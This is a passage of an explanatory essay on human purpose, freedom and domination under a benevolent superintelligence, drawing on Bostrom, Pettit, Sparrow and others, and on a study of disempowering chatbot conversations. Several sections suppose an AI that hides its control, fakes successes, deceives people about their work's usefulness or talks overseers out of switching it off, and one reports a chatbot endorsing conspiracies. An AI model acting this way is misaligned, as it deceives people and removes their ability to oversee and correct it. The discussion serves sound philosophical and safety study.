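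In deep redundancy, people also lose the practical reasons for their leisure activities. People jog to keep fit, but tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept. People study languages to speak them, but an AI could edit the knowledge into their brains. Bostrom raises the same problem about parenting, since a machine might be better than any parent at feeding, calming and teaching a child.

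If technology could keep people healthy without exercise, a man who jogs only for his health would have no reason to continue, but a man who likes running would. A child may want her own father to read the bedtime story even if a robot reads better. Deep redundancy removes the need for human effort as a means to something else, but it leaves activities that people enjoy for their own sake and those where somebody wants a particular person to take part.

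Deep redundancy also requires the AI to share its technology. If a protector god kept nanobots and brain editing secret, people would still have good reasons to exercise and study. People under a superintelligence might therefore never reach deep redundancy, but only because the AI withheld technology they would probably want.

For people who still want something to aim at, Bostrom suggests artificial purpose, which can include challenges that an AI designs to make full use of their abilities. In one of his schemes, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, so B's climb makes a real difference to A. Giving B a purpose also gives A one. The reviewer finds this a little gimmicky and suggests that playing for a team one's community cares about would be more natural.

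Some purposes require a particular person to fulfil them. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, no robot can do it for them, and no robot can fast on a believer's behalf. An AI's superior ability is irrelevant in such cases, and nobody has to be deceived. But these purposes depend on people continuing to want such things from one another. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people with access to the most advanced AI talk to it for hours a day, and losing it would feel partly like losing a best friend. If a grandmother came to prefer the AI's visits to her grandson's, she would no longer need him to visit.

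Bostrom also considers an objection based on the work of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. On Metz's theory, according to Hammerton, a meaningful life requires directing oneself towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are entirely redundant would produce none. Bostrom replies that a virtuous person could love and appreciate the good without adding to it, and would have better opportunities to do so in utopia than today. He adds that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning.

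The standard in Metz's objection also seems high. As *Astral Codex Ten* points out, most people today aren't transforming society or making unique contributions. But a nurse or bus driver still has patients or passengers who would notice if nobody came to work. Losing that kind of work would be a large change even for someone with no ambition to be important.

### Games within someone else's limits

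The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that playing games would be the only thing left to do in a utopia. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could drop it in by hand. She agrees to use a club, which is much less efficient, because without that rule there would be no golf.

Suits's full definition of a game has four parts. A game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. It allows only certain means of reaching that goal, its rules exclude more efficient means, and players accept those rules just so that they can play. In his utopia, a man who builds houses although anyone can have one on demand is playing a game, and so is another who does science although computers already hold all the answers.

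By this account, a project within limits can be well worth doing. A helicopter could take a climber to the top of Everest, but she wants to get there by climbing. Chess players have known since the 1990s that computers can beat the world champion, and they still spend years improving. So a much better machine does not spoil an activity for everyone, though these players also have families, jobs and other sources of purpose.

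It matters who sets the limits and whether people accept them. Suits's players accept a rule because it makes the game possible. A prisoner isn't playing a game by staying in his cell. Similarly, the managed town's chemists aren't playing a game when they work without equipment the AI has banned, unless they would have chosen to do without it. They may reasonably resent the ban even if the work is absorbing.

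Openness and the freedom to leave make people's projects more voluntary, but also make it harder to forget that those projects are optional. A farmer in Tegmark's traditional sector can give up at any time and eat whatever the AI provides, so her hoe is an unnecessary obstacle and farming has become a game. If the AI stopped her from leaving and stopped feeding her, she would need the harvest again and her work would matter in the old way, but only because the AI had put her at risk of starving.

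Bostrom briefly suggests a compromise, which *Astral Codex Ten* takes further. People could enter utopia-free zones where no machine would rescue them. A climber who fell there could die. She would have chosen the danger, which makes it more like a rule of a game than a restriction imposed on her. But she might change her mind after falling into a crevasse, so someone would have to decide beforehand whether the AI should respond to her cries for help. To keep the danger real, the AI would have to let her die even though it could save her.

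Sport might also suffer if people knew too much. The reviewer imagines a computer that predicts, from someone's genes and training plan, exactly how much they will lift in two years. A contest would then only show who had followed their plan most faithfully. Team games would be harder to predict, because chance gusts of wind affect the ball. An AI could keep its forecasts private, and people who wanted suspense would have good reason to agree.

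Suits himself doubted that games would be enough. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines people in utopia discovering that everything they do is a game and deciding that their lives are not worth living. If many people would react this way, an AI might do better to persuade them that the houses they build and the experiments they run are needed. A taste for games and a need to be useful may both be common, and people probably differ a lot in how strongly they feel each.

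### Paid work in a refugee camp

An experiment in Bangladesh separated the value of work from the value of pay. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45 to one of three groups. One group did paid survey work, another received the same weekly amount without working, and a control group got neither.

Work improved psychological and social well-being substantially more than cash did. Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this can't be due to happier or more energetic people choosing to work. Of those who worked, 66 percent were willing to keep working for a time without pay. An earlier version of the paper (2021) reported that the benefits of work were concentrated among men, and that cash alone did not improve well-being, even though the weekly payment was more than twice what recipients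 had in savings.

The camp resembles a managed environment in some ways. A review of the paper explains that Bangladesh bars Rohingya refugees from formal jobs, and that limits on their movement make it hard to find informal work in nearby towns. Many have nothing to do. People there valued even a modest task designed by an outsider for more than its wages. This supports the idea that a superintelligence could improve people's lives by giving them work as well as food.

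The result is weaker evidence about a rich world full of hobbies. These refugees were very poor and had few alternatives, so the experiment mainly compared work with enforced idleness. The job may also have given them company or a feeling of competence, which they could have got from a football team. The work was temporary, and people might have tired of it after ten years.

The refugees also had reason to think somebody wanted their survey answers, but people under a superintelligence might know that nobody needed their work. An experimenter could test whether this matters by adding a fourth group that did the same survey work for the same pay but was told the answers would be thrown away. If this group fared as well as the other workers, routine and company would probably be enough to explain the benefits. If it fared no better than the cash group, an AI would need to find people useful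 work or deceive them into thinking their work was useful.

Even then, 34 percent of the workers were unwilling to continue unpaid. Some may have needed the money, which would not be a problem if the AI provided for them. Others may not have valued the work that much, and would presumably be happier in the party sector.

### Rats, cats and polar bears

Many animals will also work when they don't need to. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen gave about 200 rats a dish of free food and a lever that delivered the same food. The rats still got some of their food by pressing the lever, and those with more practice got more of it that way. Researchers have since found this behaviour, which Jensen called contrafreeloading, in several other species, including pigeons and parrots.

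Animals will sometimes work for food even when they can get it free. A 1997 review by Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus found that they do this less when they are hungry or the work is hard. One explanation is that by working, an animal learns about another source of food, which would be useful if the free supply ran out. A superintelligence might guarantee that people's supplies never ran out, but people could still have the curiosity that evolved when supplies were unreliable.

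Cats are the best-known exception. Mikel Delgado and colleagues (2022) let 17 pet cats choose between food on a tray and food in a puzzle. The cats ate more from the tray and usually went to it first, and only four showed even a weak willingness to work for food. More active cats did not work more. If humans varied as much as animals do, an AI that gave everyone the same puzzles would annoy many people.

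These experiments carry over to people only loosely. A rat has no view on whether its life has a point, and it doesn't know that a researcher controls the lever it presses. The findings do suggest that animals can still like effort when they have plenty, at least if the effort is light and they are comfortable. That is some evidence against the fear that people would do nothing once a machine could do everything for them.

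Zoos have tried on a large scale to keep animals occupied. Keepers hide food, hang up puzzle feeders and add new smells or things to climb, a practice called enrichment. One aim is to reduce repetitive behaviour such as pacing. In a 2005 analysis of published studies, Ronald Swaisgood and David Shepherdson found that enrichment significantly reduced such behaviour about 53 percent of the time. It rarely eliminated the behaviour, and pacing that has become a habit can continue after an animal's conditions improve.

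Some species also do much worse in captivity than others. Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason (2003) compared carnivores and found that those with larger home ranges in the wild paced more in zoos and lost more of their young. They calculated that a typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of the smallest range a wild polar bear uses. Zookeepers can occupy a bear for an hour with a fish frozen in a block of ice, but that doesn't give it more space to roam.

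Tegmark calls the AI dictator's Earth a "highly enriched zoo environment". The AI could do far better than any real zoo, because it would have a whole planet to work with and could ask people what was missing. A woman who missed mountains could move to the mountains. But no new activity would satisfy her if she missed deciding with her neighbours what their town should become, and wanted the decision to stand even if the AI disagreed. The AI could change her mind, pretend to obey, or actually give up some of its power.

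## Whether people are free under a benevolent superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence gives that woman's town nearly everything she wanted. It returns control of the river, the prices and the news to the residents and lets their decisions stand, intervening perhaps once a century to prevent a massacre. It is kind and expects to stay kind, but if it changed its mind, it could flood the valley and nobody could stop it. The residents' domains are therefore permitted rather than guaranteed, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes the residents unfree.

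### Two ideas of freedom

On the most familiar view, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) says a person has this freedom in a choice if nobody has removed or penalized any of the options, and nobody is likely to. By that standard, people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be about as free as anyone has ever been.

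Pettit's view belongs to a tradition called republicanism, which has no connection with the American party. As *Digital Domination* (2025) explains, its modern supporters thought Berlin's scheme overlooked an important kind of unfreedom. Pettit holds that a person is free only if nobody dominates her. In a passage from 1997 that Sparrow quotes, he gives three conditions for dominating someone:

1. The dominating agent has the capacity to interfere.
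2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. It can do so in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary, in this sense, if nothing forces the agent to respect people's interests as those people see them. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", so the test became whether the person affected controls the interference.

His example is a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider allows it. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say the same of wives in 19th-century Britain and America, where law and custom gave husbands wide power over them. A wife with a gentle husband was better off than one with a cruel husband, but she still depended on his staying gentle.

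Someone can also interfere with people without dominating them. In a case Simpson takes from Pettit, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and has the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses to hand over the key that night, the friend is following the man's own instructions. Pettit thinks a government can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they control its interference in a similar way.

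| | Nobody interferes | Someone interferes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No uncontrolled power | Neighbours live under laws they control | A friend keeps the key at the drinker's request |
| Uncontrolled power | The rider leaves the reins loose | The rider pulls the reins |

No law can protect anyone completely, so Pettit uses an "eyeball test" to judge how much protection is enough. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

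Some critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the older idea of freedom as non-interference can explain what is wrong with such power if it accounts for the probability of interference. Suppose the town's AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of turning against people. The chance that it does so within 1,000 years is about 63 percent, and anyone who values non-interference should count that as a loss of freedom. If the chance were zero, these critics would see no loss, but Pettit would still see domination.

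### The pets of a kind owner

Sparrow applies Pettit's theory to friendly AI. His argument can be set out in four premises.

1. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will and they cannot effectively contest or stop it.
2. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will.
3. People could not effectively contest its decisions or remove it.
4. People under domination are unfree, however well the dominating agent treats them.

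He concludes that people living under a friendly superintelligence would be its pets and would not be free. He therefore thinks concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt any research that might produce one.

Sparrow takes his claims about the AI's power from the researchers he is criticising. They work on making a superintelligence friendly because they expect nobody could restrain an unfriendly one. Someone who doubts that an AI could gain so much power can reject his argument, but will also have less reason to worry about whether the AI is friendly.

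Sparrow also expects people to flatter the AI and to find it hard to plan while they worry about how it will react. This is less convincing if the AI is reliably kind, because after 500 years without mistreatment, people might rarely think about its power. Sparrow would answer that they would still survive only because the AI allowed them to.

In Frankfurt's case, Black stands ready to control Jones but never does. If Black's unused power doesn't reduce Jones's responsibility, it may seem that an AI's unused power wouldn't reduce anyone's freedom. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that Jones's freedom depends on why Black does nothing. Jones is free of Black if Black does nothing because Jones can stop him, but is still at Black's mercy if Black just happens to like Jones's decision.

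### Asking people first

Sparrow thinks an AI that interfered only for people's good would be a benevolent dictator. He takes more seriously the proposal that it should ask people what they want and then carry out their decisions, and he agrees that AI can help people pursue their own goals. But he says the power of a free people's government must be "hostage to reason". The government must justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and if it fails, they must be able to check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Town meetings would only be advising an AI that could ignore them, even if it had obeyed every one for a century.

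Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligence over which people have substantial formal power. It sincerely tries to do a limited job, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. It needs regular reauthorisation, and human institutions are allowed to suspend or dissolve it. Rost thinks the problem of domination would remain, because people could not judge the AI's work well enough to control it.

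Rost compares a superintelligence with a central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, they can still use the other checks. With a superintelligence, every check would depend on people's ability to evaluate its work independently, so all of them could fail together. Rost thinks that better institutions would not solve this and that political philosophers would need new theories of what makes authority acceptable.

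That verdict may be too strong if people really could switch the AI off. A council could decide whether the AI kept running without being able to follow its reasoning. The council might use the switch foolishly, or the AI might talk it out of using the switch, but the council would still have a power that no pet has over its owner.

*The Veto Variable* notes that if people could overrule an AI at any time and for any reason, they would in turn have exactly the kind of arbitrary power over it that Pettit condemns. This would be a problem if the AI were the sort of being that could be wronged by being dominated, but the paper leaves this unresolved.

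### An AI that could never want to do harm

Another proposal is to build the AI so that it never wants to harm people and never wants to change that. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree as long as the AI could harm them if it wanted to. To be free, they would need an AI that is incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that engineers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether a machine limited in this way would count as an agent. He also warns that the AI's fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own view of those interests.

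The doubt about agency is weak. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

Pettit's theory also leaves some room for the proposal. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal check on someone's power if it disables them, as a phobia does. A burglar with a paralysing fear of dogs can't rob a house that has one, even if he wants to. A superintelligence with a similar inability to touch people's gardens might not dominate the gardeners. But it might be able to edit its own mind and remove the inability whenever it liked. The gardeners would then depend on its choice not to.

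Whoever installed the limit might also have power over people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives the example of a car that won't go above a certain speed. The people who decided how to build the car, not the car itself, restrict the driver. Engineers who could revise a superintelligence's deepest aversions would similarly have power over everyone it governed, and would dominate them unless the public controlled the engineers. Making the aversions impossible to revise would prevent anyone from having that power, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake.

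### God and the alien civilisations

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them less free, but denies that this settles whether people should want one to exist.

Luck first runs Sparrow's argument with God in place of the AI. Even if God were perfectly good, consulted everyone and never interfered, God could still interfere at will, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks that people who hope God does exist, even if they doubt it, should instead give up the idea that complete freedom is desirable.

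Readers who do not hope for God can accept the conclusion about God. Those who do can point to a difference between God and an AI. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account, on which God's goodness follows from being all-knowing and perfectly free, so God cannot go wrong. An AI's goodness would depend on how well its makers built it.

In his other main argument, which doesn't involve God, Luck imagines that a friendly superintelligence gives humanity powerful technology. The technology makes people decadent, and to protect their luxury they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless the AI is able to act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the outcome is better if the AI stops them, even though it dominates them.

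He concludes that people should want "optimal freedom", as much freedom as they can have while a good agent keeps the power to interfere when that would be right. Such an agent would treat the loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. It would ignore a parent who scolded a child slightly too harshly, but would stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

The story about aliens justifies only some of the power a superintelligence would have. To prevent the attack, the AI needs the power to disable warships, not control over gardens or elections. Luck could answer that a mind able to outwit a civilisation's military would inevitably have power over its gardens too. In that case, people could only accept or refuse all of the domination, rather than choose the optimal amount. The AI in the story also acts to protect others, which is a stronger case for interference than overruling people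 for their own good.

Luck is not "particularly confident" that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, respond that his approach is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. Ignorance would make it hard to tell right domination from wrong. The people in Luck's story believe they are defending themselves, so they would see an AI that stopped their fleet as a traitor, whether it was benevolent or malicious.

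### Parents and children

Luck takes a more ordinary example of acceptable domination, parenting, from the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that removing all of parents' arbitrary power over their children would sacrifice care and intimacy that children need. She still thinks parents should raise children in whatever way involves the least domination. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he uses the example only to show that domination can sometimes be permissible.

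The comparison with parents does show that, but parents' power has limits that a superintelligence's would not have. Children grow up, and good parents prepare them to leave. If a child becomes independent at 18 and lives to 80, her parents have this power for less than a quarter of her life. People might never outgrow a superintelligence, particularly if it kept improving, and their great-grandchildren could be just as dependent as they were. The comparison would be closer if the AI planned to leave, as Yudkowsky's does, or to enhance people until they no longer needed it.

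Parents also answer to other adults. A teacher may notice bruises, a doctor may report them, and a court may take the child away. These adults are about as capable as the parents, so they can recognise abuse and act on it. Nobody would be capable enough to check a single superintelligence in this way. Rost notes that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another, which could reduce domination. People would still depend on superintelligences for protection, though, and unlike children, they would have no prospect of growing up to be their protectors' equals.

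### Neighbours who could gang up

A more general objection to Pettit would also weaken Sparrow's argument. Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, none of whom plans to interfere with him. No master could overpower him alone, but any two could together. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because any two masters could end his freedom if they changed their minds.

The same reasoning applies to neighbours. A large enough group could attack anyone, even a king or a general, and the police who might prevent it could join in. If the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, nobody who lives among other people has ever been free.

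Pettit can't simply reply that an unorganised crowd has no power, because he thinks citizens keep a government in check partly by being able to rise up together, even when they have not organised a revolt. Simpson argues that if people have this power before they organise, they could also use it against any one of their neighbours, and if they don't have it, the government dominates them all.

Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's good character, which he calls civic virtue. This counts against Sparrow's argument in two ways. A superintelligence couldn't take away a freedom that nobody had. And if good character is enough to make neighbours safe, it might also be enough to make an AI safe.

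Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might conceivably team up differ from people who are ready to. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Suppose 1,000 people live nearby and any two could overpower her, which makes 499,500 possible pairs. A pair is able to attack her only if both want to, each knows that the other wants to, and they share a plan. Most pairs would fail these conditions even if both members wanted to attack, because anyone who asked around for an accomplice would risk exposure. So the possible pairs give her no reason to fear or flatter her neighbours.

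They contrast her with an African American entering a café full of white customers in the American South in the early 20th century. If each customer knew the others would help throw him out, they dominated him even if they let him finish his coffee.

Lovett and Pettit give a similar answer about revolt. In a healthy democracy, people know that many others would support them against a government that broke the constitution. People don't expect such support for attacking a random neighbour, and the norms that help them resist the government would make that attack harder to organise.

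The reply leaves a difficult borderline case. Lovett and Pettit admit that Simpson's slave might have good reason to fear his three masters, because they could so easily organise, but say that the masters don't dominate him until they are ready to act together. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to say for certain.

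The reply mostly helps Sparrow. A single superintelligence doesn't have to find accomplices or agree on a meeting place, so it could dominate people who do not dominate one another. Resistance depends on the same conditions, since people can rise up together only if they know that others will join them and have a plan. An AI that controlled the news and the telephone network could deny them both without using force. Several AIs might also be able to coordinate within seconds, in which case people would be less safe among them than the jogger is among her neighbours.

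But the reply also limits Sparrow's argument, because it requires a dominating agent to be ready to act. A superintelligence confined to one computer, with no machines to direct and no one it could persuade, might be very dangerous without yet dominating anybody, and Sparrow's conclusion would apply only once it had the means to interfere.

Civic virtue might not make an AI's power acceptable either. Neighbours all rely on one another's restraint, since a group could overpower even the strongest of them, but a superintelligence that no crowd could overpower would not have to. Simpson is sympathetic to critics such as Niko Kolodny, who think a kind master wrongs a slave through their unequal status rather than through a loss of freedom. An ordinary voter has almost no influence over her government, but the officials are her equals and will one day leave office. If Kolodny is right, people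 under a kind superintelligence could lose that equality and still be free.

### The happy slave

People could also lose control of their lives without anyone dominating them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that acts in humanity's best interests and is better than people at choosing their meals, jobs, partners and politicians. People hand over more and more decisions, until making their own choices means accepting worse results. If a woman follows the AI's advice on everything and can stop whenever she likes, nobody dominates her, but she has little autonomy. A gardener whom a powerful AI leaves alone has plenty of autonomy but is still dominated.

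Krook claims that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and gives the example of the "happy slave". Before the American Civil War, defenders of slavery said that enslaved people in the South were happy and well cared for. Visitors heard them singing in the fields and thought they were content. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

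Douglass's testimony is strong evidence against the slaveholders, but weaker evidence about life under a kind AI. Enslaved people endured beatings, forced labour and the sale of their children, so their misery doesn't show what losing autonomy alone would do. Krook's claim about compensation could be true even if people without autonomy could be happy. Someone might believe that Nozick's experience machine would make them happy and still refuse to plug in.

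Taken literally, though, the claim that nothing could make up for any loss of autonomy is hard to accept. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. More than a million people die on the world's roads each year. Someone who accepted the claim would have to oppose a ban on human driving even if it could prevent most of those deaths. Krook worries about a car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. That would be annoying, but the owner would still choose her friends, her job and where she lived. The claim is much more plausible when applied to losing control of all these things together.

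Krook's other comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's affairs. This comparison is closer than parenting in one respect, since it concerns adults. The singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship for 13 years. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, although she was well enough to tour the world. She eventually told a judge, "I just want my life back," and the conservatorship ended in 2021.

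Krook thinks Spears's case shows how disempowering it is to have someone else make every decision, even in one's own interests. But Spears also called the arrangement abusive, so her distress may not have come from the loss of control alone. She could appeal to a court that had the power to overrule her father. People under a superintelligence's guardianship would have no such court, and the guardian itself would decide whether they were fit to manage their own affairs.

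Even if a superintelligence were willing to hand back control, people might no longer be ready to take it. Krook expects people to lose skills they stop using, including the ability to make decisions. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who use AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey found a correlation in self-reports, so it doesn't show that AI use caused a lasting loss of skill. But if people did lose the ability to run a town, they might leave the job to the AI permanently, even if the AI had never forbidden them to take it back.

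## Whether people inside could tell, and take control back

Part of the premise about occupation is that people would not resist effectively. Residents who had forgotten how to run a town would struggle to take it back, but they would have no reason to try unless they knew that something else was running it. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, everyone knows that an AI is in control, while in his protector god scenario, many people doubt that one exists. People might also know that an AI supplies the electricity and writes the news without knowing how much else it decides.

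### What a resident could infer

Suppose a resident of the managed town suspects that a hidden AI is managing it. She can read the news, look at instruments and ask her AI adviser, but if she is right, all of these pass through the manager. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which any piece of evidence should change her mind:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if managed) / P(evidence if not managed)

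The table uses invented probabilities and treats each observation separately. She starts at 50 percent each time, which is odds of 1 to 1.

| What she observes | Probability if managed | Probability if not managed | Her estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is content with her life | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Her campaign for a new library succeeds | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Her adviser tells her that nobody manages the town | 99% | 99% | 50% |
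| Her attempt to build a chip workshop fails | 98% | 70% | 58% |
| Ten separate attempts to build one fail | 82% | 2.8% | 97% |
| An attempt succeeds | 2% | 30% | 6% |

Her contentment barely changes the estimate, because she would be content under a competent manager or in a well-run free town. The library doesn't help either, because the AI has no reason to care about libraries. The adviser's denial is worthless as evidence, because a manager that wanted to stay hidden would make sure she heard it.

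She learns more by trying things that a manager would want to stop. One failure is weak evidence, because chip workshops are hard to build anyway. Ten failures are nearly conclusive if they are independent, but if all ten happened because the town lacks one precise machine tool, they are little more evidence than one. Her conclusion also depends on how likely she thought interference was before she began. A neighbour who initially put the chance that a manager was interfering at 1 in 1,000 would reach only about 3 percent after ten independent failures, and might reasonably call her paranoid.

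An apparent success could also mislead her. If the AI would fake a working workshop half the time, she would be more likely to see a success in a managed town than in a free one. Seeing one should therefore raise her estimate that the town is managed above 60 percent. To rule out a fake, she would need at least one instrument that the AI had not made and could not tamper with.

Residents could run better tests together. Yudkowsky's worker could not tell from her bank statement whether the AI gave her a fixed $250 or would have topped her up to a million dollars whatever she earned. But a hundred such workers could draw lots to choose fifty who would stop working. The idle fifty would end up poor if the gifts were fixed, and as rich as the rest if the AI topped everyone up. The AI might notice the draw and withhold its top-ups until the experiment ended. But then it could hide its policy only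 by suspending it, so as long as the workers kept testing, their work would still affect how much money they had.

Even a well-meaning superintelligence might prefer people not to find out that it controls them. *Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?* suggests that an aligned one could value the human experience of free will and keep putting people in situations that call for careful decisions, although the choices and their results would be "fake" in some sense. People would then feel that they had decided something important whether or not a superintelligence was in control, so the feeling would not help them tell.

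### Wanting what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes concludes that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story as his model for what he called adaptive preferences, which are wants that people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. He distinguished them from deliberate efforts to want less, such as the Stoics recommended, in which people know what they are giving up and why.

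People can adapt their preferences to what is available without anyone planning it. In *Walden Two*, Frazier had to condition the community's members to want only what they could have, but the managed town's residents might come to do so on their own. A chemist who has spent thirty years among workshops that refuse to build engines may sincerely say that engines never interested her.

Elster concluded that satisfying people's wants can't be the only test of whether a society is good, because the society may have shaped those wants. Sen gives an example from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 percent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 percent of widows. Widows were generally worse off, so relying on their answers would have sent doctors to the wrong people.

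But discounting what people say about their own lives is dangerous. If a resident's approval doesn't count, someone else has to decide what she really wants, and husbands and colonial governors have often claimed to know. The philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a secluded Muslim community in Old Delhi who found veiling hot and restrictive but also valued the modesty and status it gave them. She argues that they were making the best bargain they could under constraints they understood, and that outsiders should not treat them as dupes.

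A superintelligence could use Elster's idea against the residents as well. If they demanded control of the river, it could reply that they wanted it only because their parents had taught them to admire self-government. It might then ignore them for their own good.

Someone can doubt that approval settles the matter without claiming a right to overrule anyone. They can offer the missing option and ask again. If the chemist could use an unrestricted workshop down the road and still preferred her old projects, nobody could say she preferred them only because the alternative was unavailable. But in a managed environment, people can't run this test without the manager's cooperation, because only the manager can open the workshop.

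### Lottery tickets and the feeling of control

Residents might also approve of the town because they think they control more of it than they do. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer published six experiments on a small version of this mistake, which she called the illusion of control. In the best known, people who had picked their own $1 lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while people who had not chosen theirs wanted $1.96. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another, in which some people got their ticket in stages over several days and others got it all at once. Langer then offered to exchange it for a ticket in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of the people who got their ticket in stages, 64 percent kept it, compared with 32 percent of the others.

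Later experiments give little support for the idea that choice by itself makes people feel in control. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, whose four attempts to replicate Langer's result and a similar one all failed. If choice by itself did make people feel in control, an AI could satisfy them with choices that changed nothing.

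*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or had a computer choose for them, and won 20 cents if the winning number was among the three. Those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

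In the few cases where choosers felt luckier, Klusowski and colleagues attribute this to beliefs they already held. Someone who thinks the middle ticket of three is lucky will pick it if allowed to and rate her chances highly, but choosing did not create the belief. Langer's participants may also have asked for more money because they liked the football player pictured on their ticket, or because they dreaded selling it and seeing it win.

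An AI that wanted to mislead residents into feeling capable might do better to let their first projects succeed than to offer them empty choices. In a separate 1975 study, Langer and Jane Roth found that people who won often at the start of a game of pure chance came to think they were good at predicting it. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2022 online replication that found the same effect, though smaller.

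But most choices in the managed town have real effects. Barley comes up where farmers plant it, and the mayor residents elect takes office. Residents would be right to think they control these things. They would be mistaken only if they inferred from many small successes that they could also change the town's limits. The lottery experiments do not test that inference.

### What people already hand over to AI

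People have started voluntarily handing personal judgements to AI. In the largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with its own chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, and for ones in which people delegated moral judgements, or actions that depended on their own values, to Claude. They rated each of the three from none to severe.

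Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, occurring in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred at a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But at 0.076 percent, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 cases a day. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. Some people had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, choose the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked it whether they should shower or eat first.

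These figures describe what a conversation could do to someone. In 0.048 percent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. In the first group, some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracies that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed the conspiracies when the conversation ended. In the second group, users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and some complained that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who realise their mistake a month later may never tell the chatbot.

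The classifications are approximate. More than 95 percent of the AI's ratings came within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 others that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. The share was below average only when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret.

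In terms of the resident's calculation, people were more likely to give a thumbs up when something might be going wrong, so a thumbs up could not serve as a warning. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The share of rated conversations that were worrying also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have contributed, and so may changes in who left ratings or how much people confided.

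Training on approval might not correct disempowering answers. Developers use preference models to score possible answers by how much people would like them, then train chatbots to produce high-scoring answers. When researchers used such a model to choose answers to 360 prompts designed to invite over-reliance, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

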